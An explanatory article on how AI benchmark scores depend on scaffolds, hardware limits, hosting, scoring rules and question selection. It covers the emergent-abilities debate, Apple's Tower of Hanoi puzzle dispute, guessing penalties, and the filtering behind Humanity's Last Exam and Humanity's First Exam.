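The difference in token use between scaffolds can also be much smaller. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in the mini-swe-agent scaffold, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. If an evaluation has a fixed token budget, even a twofold difference in token use can change the score, because the model will run out of tokens sooner in the scaffold that uses more.

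### Memory and hosting

Even with the same scaffold, the computer that runs the test can change the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, another benchmark of command-line tasks. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had been stopping any task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the official leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. Anthropic ran one Claude model under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

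Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% when tasks could use three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate rose by six percentage points in total. The rise up to three times the recommended resources was small enough to be chance, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost four, so more than two of those points must have come from tasks that had previously failed without crashing.

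With more memory, the agent could use methods that the limit had ruled out. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. The memory limit thus determines which approach succeeds, and a tight limit might suit only buyers with small servers.

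The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Giving agents five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points on agent leaderboards unless they know the evaluators matched these conditions.

An open model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, four times each. Every model's score varied by host, and newer models' scores were hurt more. Some hosts cut replies short or rejected requests because of heavy traffic. In one case, the reasoning setting for gpt-oss never reached the host, so the model performed equally well at low, medium and high effort.

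In this experiment, Epoch AI counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer, although it normally resolves such errors before publishing a score. The experiment therefore shows how much hosting could distort a careless evaluation, and Epoch AI's published scores should be less affected. A host may also compress a model's weights to save money, so the evaluator may be testing a slightly different model under the same name.

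### Conditions that make a test easier

Most of these changes removed obstacles, but test conditions can also help a model in ways that the real task wouldn't. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network that AISI has built. Its security is stronger than in The Last Ones, the simulated attack described earlier, and AISI didn't plant a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

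Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, and because of a setup error, the models started with more access than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results don't show what the models would do with those safeguards in place.

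Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence that the model succeeds reliably under these conditions. A model that succeeded only 75% of the time would succeed in all twelve attempts about 3% of the time. But more runs with the same setup couldn't show whether the model would succeed against a security team that noticed the attack and responded. To find out, AISI would have to rerun the test with defenders. It would also have to correct the starting access in a separate run to learn how much the error had helped.

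The comparison between models depends less on these conditions because AISI kept the test the same and changed the model, the reverse of the other experiments here. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed every time, the access alone didn't make the network easy, and the newer models must have had some ability that Sol lacked. Their advantage might shrink in a defended network, where stealth could matter more than finding a way in.

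Favourable conditions can be realistic. A criminal who has already stolen an employee's password also starts with some access, and many companies have nobody watching their networks at night. An official could reasonably treat the result as evidence about attacks on such companies, though it is weaker evidence about attacks on a well-defended bank.

### A standard scaffold or the best one

Since scaffolds can change scores so much, evaluators have to decide which to use. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold, such as mini-swe-agent, for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do. A standard scaffold makes the test easier to repeat and prevents anyone from raising one model's score by fitting the software to the benchmark.

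But as with prompts, using the same scaffold for every model doesn't make the comparison neutral. Suppose two models get these scores in two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 45% | 65% |

If the evaluator tests both models with Scaffold 1, Model A wins by 15 points, but if both use Scaffold 2, Model B wins by 15. Each result is correct for its scaffold. When each model uses its best scaffold, Model B wins by 5 points. A company that already uses Scaffold 1 and can't change it should still buy Model A.

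The best-scaffold comparison can also unfairly favor whichever model receives more work. Developers know their own models well and have often spent months improving the software around them, while an outside evaluator may have a day or two for each model. The Decoder reports that open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones, and that AISI thought its tests might slightly underestimate the open models because nobody had tuned those models for the evaluations. Some of the gap could therefore be due to differences in preparation.

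An evaluator can reduce this problem by giving each model the same number of attempts at finding a good scaffold, on tasks that don't count towards the score. The report should also include each model's score in a common scaffold, so readers can see how much the search contributed. This requires more runs than testing each model once, and equal effort may still favour a model that suits well-known scaffolds.

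Fairness matters much less when the aim is to find out whether a model could be dangerous. In *EverydayBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna did 13% of the everyday tasks in Qwen Code and 32% in Codex, so an evaluator who had tested it only in Qwen Code would have underestimated what it could do. Even 32% is only the best result from the four scaffolds tested with Luna, and a determined user could try many more.

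## Scoring the same answers in different ways

When an evaluator changes a prompt or a scaffold, the model produces new answers, which may differ from the old ones for several reasons at once. If the evaluator instead scores the same answers under two rules, any difference in the score comes from the rules.

Changing the scoring rule can reverse a ranking. In the score-keeping test described earlier, Hou and colleagues gave models up to 512 tokens to answer 60 problems and scored the same replies under two rules. When replies were marked correct only if they contained a single number, the right one, GPT-5.2 got 56 right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 15. When the last number in the reply counted as the answer, GPT-5.2 still got 56, but Opus got all 60. Most of Opus's replies ended with the right number but also contained others.

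Re-scoring has one important limit. It can't show what a model would have written if the evaluator had told it about the other rule.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing marks

The best-known dispute about scoring rules concerns how abilities appear as models get larger. On some tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, small models scored close to zero and then a larger one did well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If abilities develop this way, a dangerous one could also appear without warning.

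In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness mostly came from the marking. Suppose an answer has *L* steps, such as the digits of a sum, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the answer earns a mark only when every step is right, the chance of a mark is

$$\underbrace{p \times p \times \cdots \times p}_{L \text{ times}} = p^L$$

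For an answer with 20 steps, this gives:

| Chance that each step is right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

As *p* increases from 0.90 to 0.99, the average number of mistakes falls by less than two, but the score rises from 12% to 82%.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues started from the observation that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows. They wrote the loss as (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), and raising it to the power *L* gives

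$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \exp\left(-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Accuracy changes smoothly under this formula, but when *L* is large, it stays near zero for small models and then climbs steeply, which on a chart looks like an ability appearing suddenly.

The derivation assumes that the steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true. At the opposite extreme, a model gets either all the steps right or all of them wrong, so the score equals *p* and rises only from 90% to 99%. Real models fall between these extremes, so the formula alone can't show how much of a particular jump comes from the marking.

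Schaeffer and colleagues therefore re-scored real answers. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under all-or-nothing scoring, performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, performance rose smoothly.

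They also found that some of the zeros came from using too few questions. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. With more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

Multiple-choice scoring can produce jumps in another way. If a question has two options and the model gets a mark for assigning the higher probability to the correct one, a model that moves from 49% to 51% on that option goes from no credit to full credit. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, this kind of scoring and exact matching accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other results used the same two rules, so the re-scored answers are better evidence.

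All-or-nothing marks are still valid, and as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, Schaeffer and colleagues don't tell researchers to stop using them. Someone adding up a bill needs every digit to be right, so for that person a model that moves from 12% to 82% has suddenly become useful. But that jump doesn't show that something equally sudden happened inside the model.

### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

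Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes and compared their benchmark scores with their loss. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which used exam questions and maths problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The exam results had the same threshold when Du and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the correct option instead of marking answers right or wrong.

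Another smooth measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to show that some apparent jumps disappear. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. If a model puts all its confidence in one of four options at random, it scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. If it gives each option 25%, it always scores

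$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

A model could therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. Du and colleagues found that their models scored no better than 0.75 before the threshold, so the smooth improvement wasn't evidence that they had begun to learn the material.

Du and colleagues' results support a definite starting point more than a leap, since scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give better evidence of leaps. They trained small models to add numbers hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add longer numbers than it had trained on and one that mostly couldn't. The groups remained distinct under a continuous measure based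 on the model's worst error in each answer.

As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. A researcher who trains one model at each size will often see a failure followed by a success, and may conclude that the larger size was necessary, even though one in five of the smaller models would have succeeded. Developers can easily make this mistake because they rarely train a large model more than once.

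Zhao and colleagues found two groups on MMLU as well, after they reset the last layer of a small Qwen model and retrained it 80 times. One group scored near 0% and the other at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The models in the low group hadn't learned to answer in multiple-choice form. This split also persisted under a continuous measure, so the scoring method didn't create it. But it reflects the models' ability to take the test, and we can learn little from it about their knowledge of the subjects.

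A smooth measure can also hide jumps by averaging them. If a model learns each of 50 skills suddenly, but at different times, its average performance may rise almost steadily. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the overall loss into the losses on groups of similar examples and found abrupt improvements that the total had hidden.

By late 2026, the dispute had narrowed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Researchers have observed sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and inside models during training. It is still unclear which jumps in test scores reflect a change in how the model works. The two needn't happen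 together, since a mechanism can develop gradually before it visibly affects the answers.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a similar argument began over puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. It used four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of pieces, and in Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

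Accuracy on each puzzle fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Close to that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues described the result as a "complete accuracy collapse" and suggested that it revealed a fundamental limit on reasoning.

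The scoring rule gave credit only if every move was legal and the last one completed the puzzle. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so adding one disk roughly doubles *L* in the formula above. A model whose accuracy on each move never changed would still appear to collapse:

| Disks | Fewest moves | Puzzle solved if each move is 99% reliable | Puzzle solved if each move is 99.9% reliable |
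|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

But a constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple results well. Shojaee and colleagues also recorded where each answer first went wrong, which scores the same answers in more detail. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40, which suggests that each move was about 97.5% reliable. At that rate, Claude would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time. It actually solved it almost every time, so its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

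Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve a collapse of reasoning. They agree that treating errors as independent fits the data poorly. In their account, small errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up over a long task, and the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, *r*, is a rate of noise, and the other, *q*, is roughly the number of different ways the model could plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to

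$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

where *c* is the length of the task. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The model does almost perfectly and then fails quickly, though nothing about how it works has changed.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on three models and eight repetitive tasks, with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results closely but failed completely on one task until they modified the problem. A good fit shows that a steep fall in accuracy isn't enough to establish a fundamental limit, though it doesn't prove that errors build up in the way they propose.

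### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised two objections to the protocol. One was that long solutions don't fit within the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, the final list for 12 disks takes around 41,000 tokens. The list for 13 disks takes around 82,000, which is over the limit, so any model that tried to list every move was certain to fail.

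The limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, however, because that solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. An earlier version of the reply suggested that it could, assuming that models repeat the whole list of moves as they reason. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen dropped the assumption and argued instead that models choose to stop early. Some do write that they will stop to keep the answer short, and such an answer gets the same score as one with an illegal move. But stopping early doesn't explain the illegal moves around move 40. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and kept their conclusion.

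Later experiments support them on this point. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested puzzles with up to eight disks, allowed 30,000 tokens, and also found that the token limit wasn't the main obstacle.

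Lawsen's other objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. The Apple researchers had included such puzzles and marked every answer wrong, including any that correctly called the puzzle impossible. Those zeros fail Eddington's test completely, because anyone who knew the puzzle and the scoring rule could have predicted them without running a model.

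The revised Apple paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and reports that most models had already failed at three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. These results don't contradict the failures on tightly constrained versions, because a bigger boat makes the puzzle much easier.

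Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, nearly all the programs were correct. This changed the task as well as the marking. A model may have seen that program many times in its training data, and writing it doesn't require keeping track of where the disks are. Shojaee and colleagues gave this as their reason for not allowing tools, and compared the restriction to a maths exam in which students must work out integrals by hand.

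Newer models still fail at long, exact work. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on a different task that requires a long chain of steps. Without tools, each model got 3 out of 100 right at a depth of 127. At a depth of 255, one got 1 right and the other got none. No requests failed, so failed requests can't explain the low scores. When the models could write and run code, they got 44 out of 50 right. Which score matters depends on whether someone wants to know what the model can do with a code tool (88%) or unaided (1%).

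### Answer matching and prompt sensitivity

A poor scoring rule can also make a model seem more sensitive to wording than it is. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly under either of two prompts, but replies with a letter under one and a sentence under the other. If the marking software recognises 95% of the correct letters and 60% of the correct sentences, the scores will be 76% and 48%. The wording will appear to change the model's accuracy by 28 points, although its accuracy was the same under both prompts.

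Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Under the usual scoring methods, such as strict text matching, scores varied a lot between prompts. When another language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning, scores varied much less and model rankings were more stable, because the judge could recognise correct answers in unfamiliar wording. AI judges also have problems, including disagreements with one another.

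A better scoring rule can reverse a prompt's measured effect rather than just remove it. In the score-keeping test, asking models to write out their steps drastically lowered scores when the rule accepted only replies containing a single number, but greatly raised them when the rule scored the last number in the reply.

Such errors can affect a study's conclusions as well as its scores. In the safety benchmark project described earlier, Gringras found that scoring the replies by keyword would have changed four of the five findings.

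### Code that passes its tests

Coding benchmarks usually run automatic tests on a model's code and count the task as solved if they all pass. This is quick and consistent, but the tests cover only what their writers thought to check. A software project's maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions and comes with its own tests and documentation.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but reviewers judged that none of it was ready to merge into the project. The code that passed needed an estimated 20 to 30 more minutes of human work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have taken for the whole task.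 The agent was therefore more useful than a score of zero suggests, but less useful than 38% suggests.

A larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to their own projects. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. Because human reviewers are inconsistent too, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. Without the human-written changes, a reader might have blamed the models for rejections that human contributors could also expect.

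The agents had no chance to revise their code in response to comments, although human contributors often do so several times before a project accepts it. The study therefore measured first drafts, and some rejected changes might have needed only a small correction.

The AI company Cognition uses a similar standard in its benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%, in a November 2026 comparison by its developer, Anthropic. The difference between this score and one from a tests-only benchmark would not measure the effect of the scoring rule alone, because the tasks differ too. METR's studies are more informative about that effect because they applied both standards to the same code.

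The better standard depends on who will use the code. Passing the tests may be enough for a researcher who needs a script for one afternoon, but a company that will maintain the code for ten years should care more about whether its engineers would accept it.

### Penalties for wrong guesses

Most benchmarks give a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance the same mark, zero. A model can then only gain by guessing. If a wrong answer costs *k* marks and a right one earns one mark, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth

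$$p - k(1 - p)$$

on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of one mark, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three marks, only if it is more than 75% sure.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and reports the percentage that got a wrong answer. In October and November 2026, this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gaps are large.

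To see how much a penalty could matter, suppose all four models answered half the questions correctly and lost one mark for each wrong answer. Astra would answer 59% of the other half wrongly, or 29.5% of all the questions, and its net score would be 50 − 29.5 = 20.5. The last column of the table gives the accuracy each model would need to match Argon's net score of 48.

| Model | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | Net score if 50% of answers are correct | Accuracy needed for a net score of 48 |
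|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 20.5 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 25.0 | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 44.5 | 53% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48.0 | 50% |

This example uses real guessing rates and invented accuracies. If Astra answered 60% of the questions correctly and Argon 50%, Astra would lead by ten points without a penalty and trail by about 12 points with one.

A doctor who might act on a false answer would probably want a heavy penalty for wrong answers. Someone looking for ideas who checks each one may prefer a model that always tries. A penalised score doesn't measure knowledge alone, because it also depends on how well a model recognises what it doesn't know and how willing it is to say so. Adding the penalty afterwards may also be unfair to a model that guessed because nothing in the prompt discouraged it. An evaluator who wants to know how well models handle a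 penalty should state it in the prompt and collect new answers.

### Distorting an ability or defining another

A scoring rule defines an ability worth measuring if someone has reason to care about the difference between the answers it accepts and those it rejects. When Apple's researchers marked every answer to an impossible puzzle wrong, the score was a mistake, because a test that no answer can pass is useless. METR's maintainers, who rejected code that worked, were applying a standard that many employers share.

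Whether the rule distorts the result depends on what the evaluator claims to have measured. Opus's 15 out of 60 under the one-number rule fairly measures how often its answers would work in a program that needs a single number. The result is misleading when someone cites it as evidence that Opus can't keep score.

The same applies to all-or-nothing marks. A model that makes one illegal move in 255 hasn't solved the Tower of Hanoi, and if the moves were instructions to a factory robot, the mistake might be expensive. But a mark of zero doesn't distinguish this model from one that fails on its second move. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can follow a procedure should also report how far the model got, as Shojaee and colleagues did.

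Evaluators can't foresee every reader's purpose, but they can publish the answers along with the scores. Hou and colleagues released theirs, so a reader who objects to the one-number rule can apply another without paying to run 18 models again. If a developer has since withdrawn a commercial model, the saved answers may be the only way to find out how the model would have scored under a different rule.

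## How benchmark items and published results are chosen

Rescoring saved answers can't show how a model would have done on questions that the benchmark's makers left out. For that, researchers have to examine where the questions come from, which ones the makers discard and which results developers publish. Each of these choices can affect which capabilities appear in the results.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

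In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined benchmarks for *construct validity*, or how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a first screening by a language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts read those papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

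Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they tested. The reviewers judged that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Researchers understand "harmlessness", for example, in many ways. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. If two benchmarks for "reasoning" use different definitions, they may rank the same models differently without either being wrong.

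Many benchmark makers also used whatever questions were easy to get. About 12% relied entirely on readily available material and another 27% used some, while only 17% chose any of their items at random. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions keep the arithmetic simple because calculators are banned. A model's score on these questions therefore won't predict how well it handles harder arithmetic.

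Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest, readers can't easily tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose items that represent the whole task. They should state the limitations of any data they reuse and prepare for models that have already seen the items. They should compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors, and explain why the test is a valid measure of the ability.

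The review applies this advice to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its makers said clearly what it covers, but solving the problems takes reading comprehension, reasoning and arithmetic, and an arithmetic error can hide sound reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest asking the model for a mathematical expression and having the marking software calculate the result. They also recommend keeping some questions unpublished. Models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they saw the published ones in training.

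These percentages are approximate, because when two people reviewed 46 of the papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It describes how researchers build benchmarks but doesn't measure how inaccurate the scores are, which depends on the particular choices researchers make.

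### Keeping the questions that models fail

Benchmark makers often discard questions that current models can answer, because a question that every model gets right can't distinguish between them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used this filter to build a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 questions qualified after more than 70,000 attempts, and human experts selected the final set from those.

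In the original paper, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full exam, 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were "partially by design".

To see what such a filter can do, suppose two equally able models each have a 95% chance of solving any of 600 easy items and a 32.5% chance of solving any of 400 hard ones. On average, each will solve 570 easy items and 130 hard ones, or 70% of the total. Suppose the benchmark's maker then runs the first model once and keeps only the 300 items it failed.

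| | Items the first model failed | Of these, items the second model should solve |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 28.5 |
| Hard | 270 | 87.75 |
| Total | 300 | 116.25 (39%) |

Suppose a benchmark maker keeps only the 300 items that one model failed, then tests a second, equally capable model on them. The first model scores 0 by construction and the second scores about 39%, so a reader would think the second model was much better. If the maker ran the first model again on the same items, it should also score about 39%, because it failed some of them only by bad luck.

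A fresh run makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't restore the original 70%, because hard items now make up 90% of the set, up from 40%.

This example assumes that a model's luck is independent on every attempt. At the other extreme, a model might fail the same 300 items every time and score 0 again on a fresh run. The Last Exam seems to have been close to that extreme. Four of the filtering models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% when Phan and colleagues tested them on the finished exam. In the worked example, filtering with six equally able models would still leave scores of about 32.5% on a fresh run, because it would remove nearly all the easy items but wouldn't make the hard ones harder. Grok 2, which wasn't part of the filter, scored only 3.0%. So most of the questions were too hard for the models of the time.

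The filter may still have distorted some comparisons. On the questions without images, o1 scored 7.8% and o3-mini 13.4%. Contributors had discarded the exact-answer questions that o1 got right, but nobody had done the same for o3-mini, so part of o3-mini's lead could come from the filter.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on the exam. Claude could use tools and o1 could not, so the difference between their scores isn't an exact measure of progress, but it is far too large for tool use to be the main reason. The 8% showed how the models of early 2025 did on questions that people had picked to defeat them. Anyone who read it as the share of expert knowledge that AI had mastered would have badly underestimated those models.

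Claude scored 74.2%, but some of the 25.8% it lost may reflect errors in the answer key rather than a lack of ability. In an audit of a sample of the questions, experts disputed 15.4% of the official answers.

### Simple questions that some model got wrong

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for model failures on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variations on each question and checked that some model got these wrong too. The final set has 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all.

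This filter is much weaker than the Last Exam's. If each of the five models had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of their 20 attempts would fail about 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. So the filter can let through many questions that models nearly always get right.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues used a stricter measure, which counts a family of four questions only if the model answers each question correctly four times. On that measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

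Inconsistency between tries explains little of this drop in Astra's case, because the model failed nearly the same questions every time. Its single-try score was 97.8%. If it had failed at random 2.2% of the time, it would have got 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time, but its actual score was much higher. About 12 of the 544 questions would account for its errors, and if those came from 12 different families, Astra would pass 124 of the 136 families, or 91%. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the missing marks to questions that a model failed every time and half to questions that it failed only sometimes.

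Neither measure shows how often models get ordinary simple questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues say they chose these questions to expose weaknesses, so the failure rate on everyday questions is probably lower. But 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after they had finished collecting questions, so the questions weren't chosen to expose those models' weaknesses in particular.

The human results have the opposite bias. Four people tried the first question in each family with only pen and paper, and Kelly and colleagues dropped the family if fewer than three succeeded. People answered 80.3% of the 315 candidate questions correctly, but 90.8% of the 136 that remained after this and later checks. Dropping questions that people failed, and keeping only those that some model failed, makes people look better compared with models. The best models still beat the human average on a single try.

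### Questions outside a model's range

Even if nobody filters the questions by how models do on them, a test can distinguish between models only if its questions are neither too hard nor too easy for them. Suppose three models each attempt 100 questions at three levels of difficulty:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions solved | 90 | 99 | 100 |
| Medium questions solved | 20 | 60 | 90 |
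| Hard questions solved | 0 | 1 | 30 |

An evaluator who used only the hard questions couldn't tell A from B, even though B solves three times as many medium questions as A. An evaluator who used only the easy questions would think B and C were about equal.

In early 2025, Humanity's Last Exam could not reliably distinguish between models at the bottom of its range. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Grok 2 scored 3.0%, a gap no larger than the standard error of each score. Phan and colleagues warn readers not to treat small changes near zero as progress. Older benchmarks such as MMLU have the same problem at the top of their range, where leading models had already passed 90%.

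A maker who can afford 1,000 questions has to choose between precision and range. If all the questions are about equally difficult, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of only 1.6 percentage points, but the test is nearly useless for much weaker or stronger models. Spreading the questions over ten levels of difficulty covers many more models. But there are then only 100 questions at each level, and a model's score at the level where it solves half has a standard error of 5 points. (Item response models, which combine evidence from questions of different difficulty, recover some of this precision.)

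The scoring rule can also move a test's range. Kelly and colleagues calculated several scores from the same replies to the First Exam:

| What counts as success | Lowest of 18 models | Highest of 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer in 16 tries at a family | 98.5% | 100% |
| A right answer on a single try at a question | 68.7% | 97.8% |
| 16 right answers in 16 tries at a family | 18.6% | 92.4% |

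On the first measure, the small model GPT-6 Luna scores 98.5%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. On the last, Luna scores 25.6% and Astra 92.4%. The most lenient measure is still useful for finding out whether a model can ever answer such questions, but not for choosing which model to rely on.

### Questions that software can mark

Most benchmark makers also leave out work that software can't easily mark. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks at least partly used exact matching against a stored answer. For the Last Exam, Phan and colleagues told reviewers to reject questions that asked for a proof or an explanation. The exam therefore gives no credit for proofs, which models have since helped to produce. Kelly and colleagues cite a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis from November 2026.

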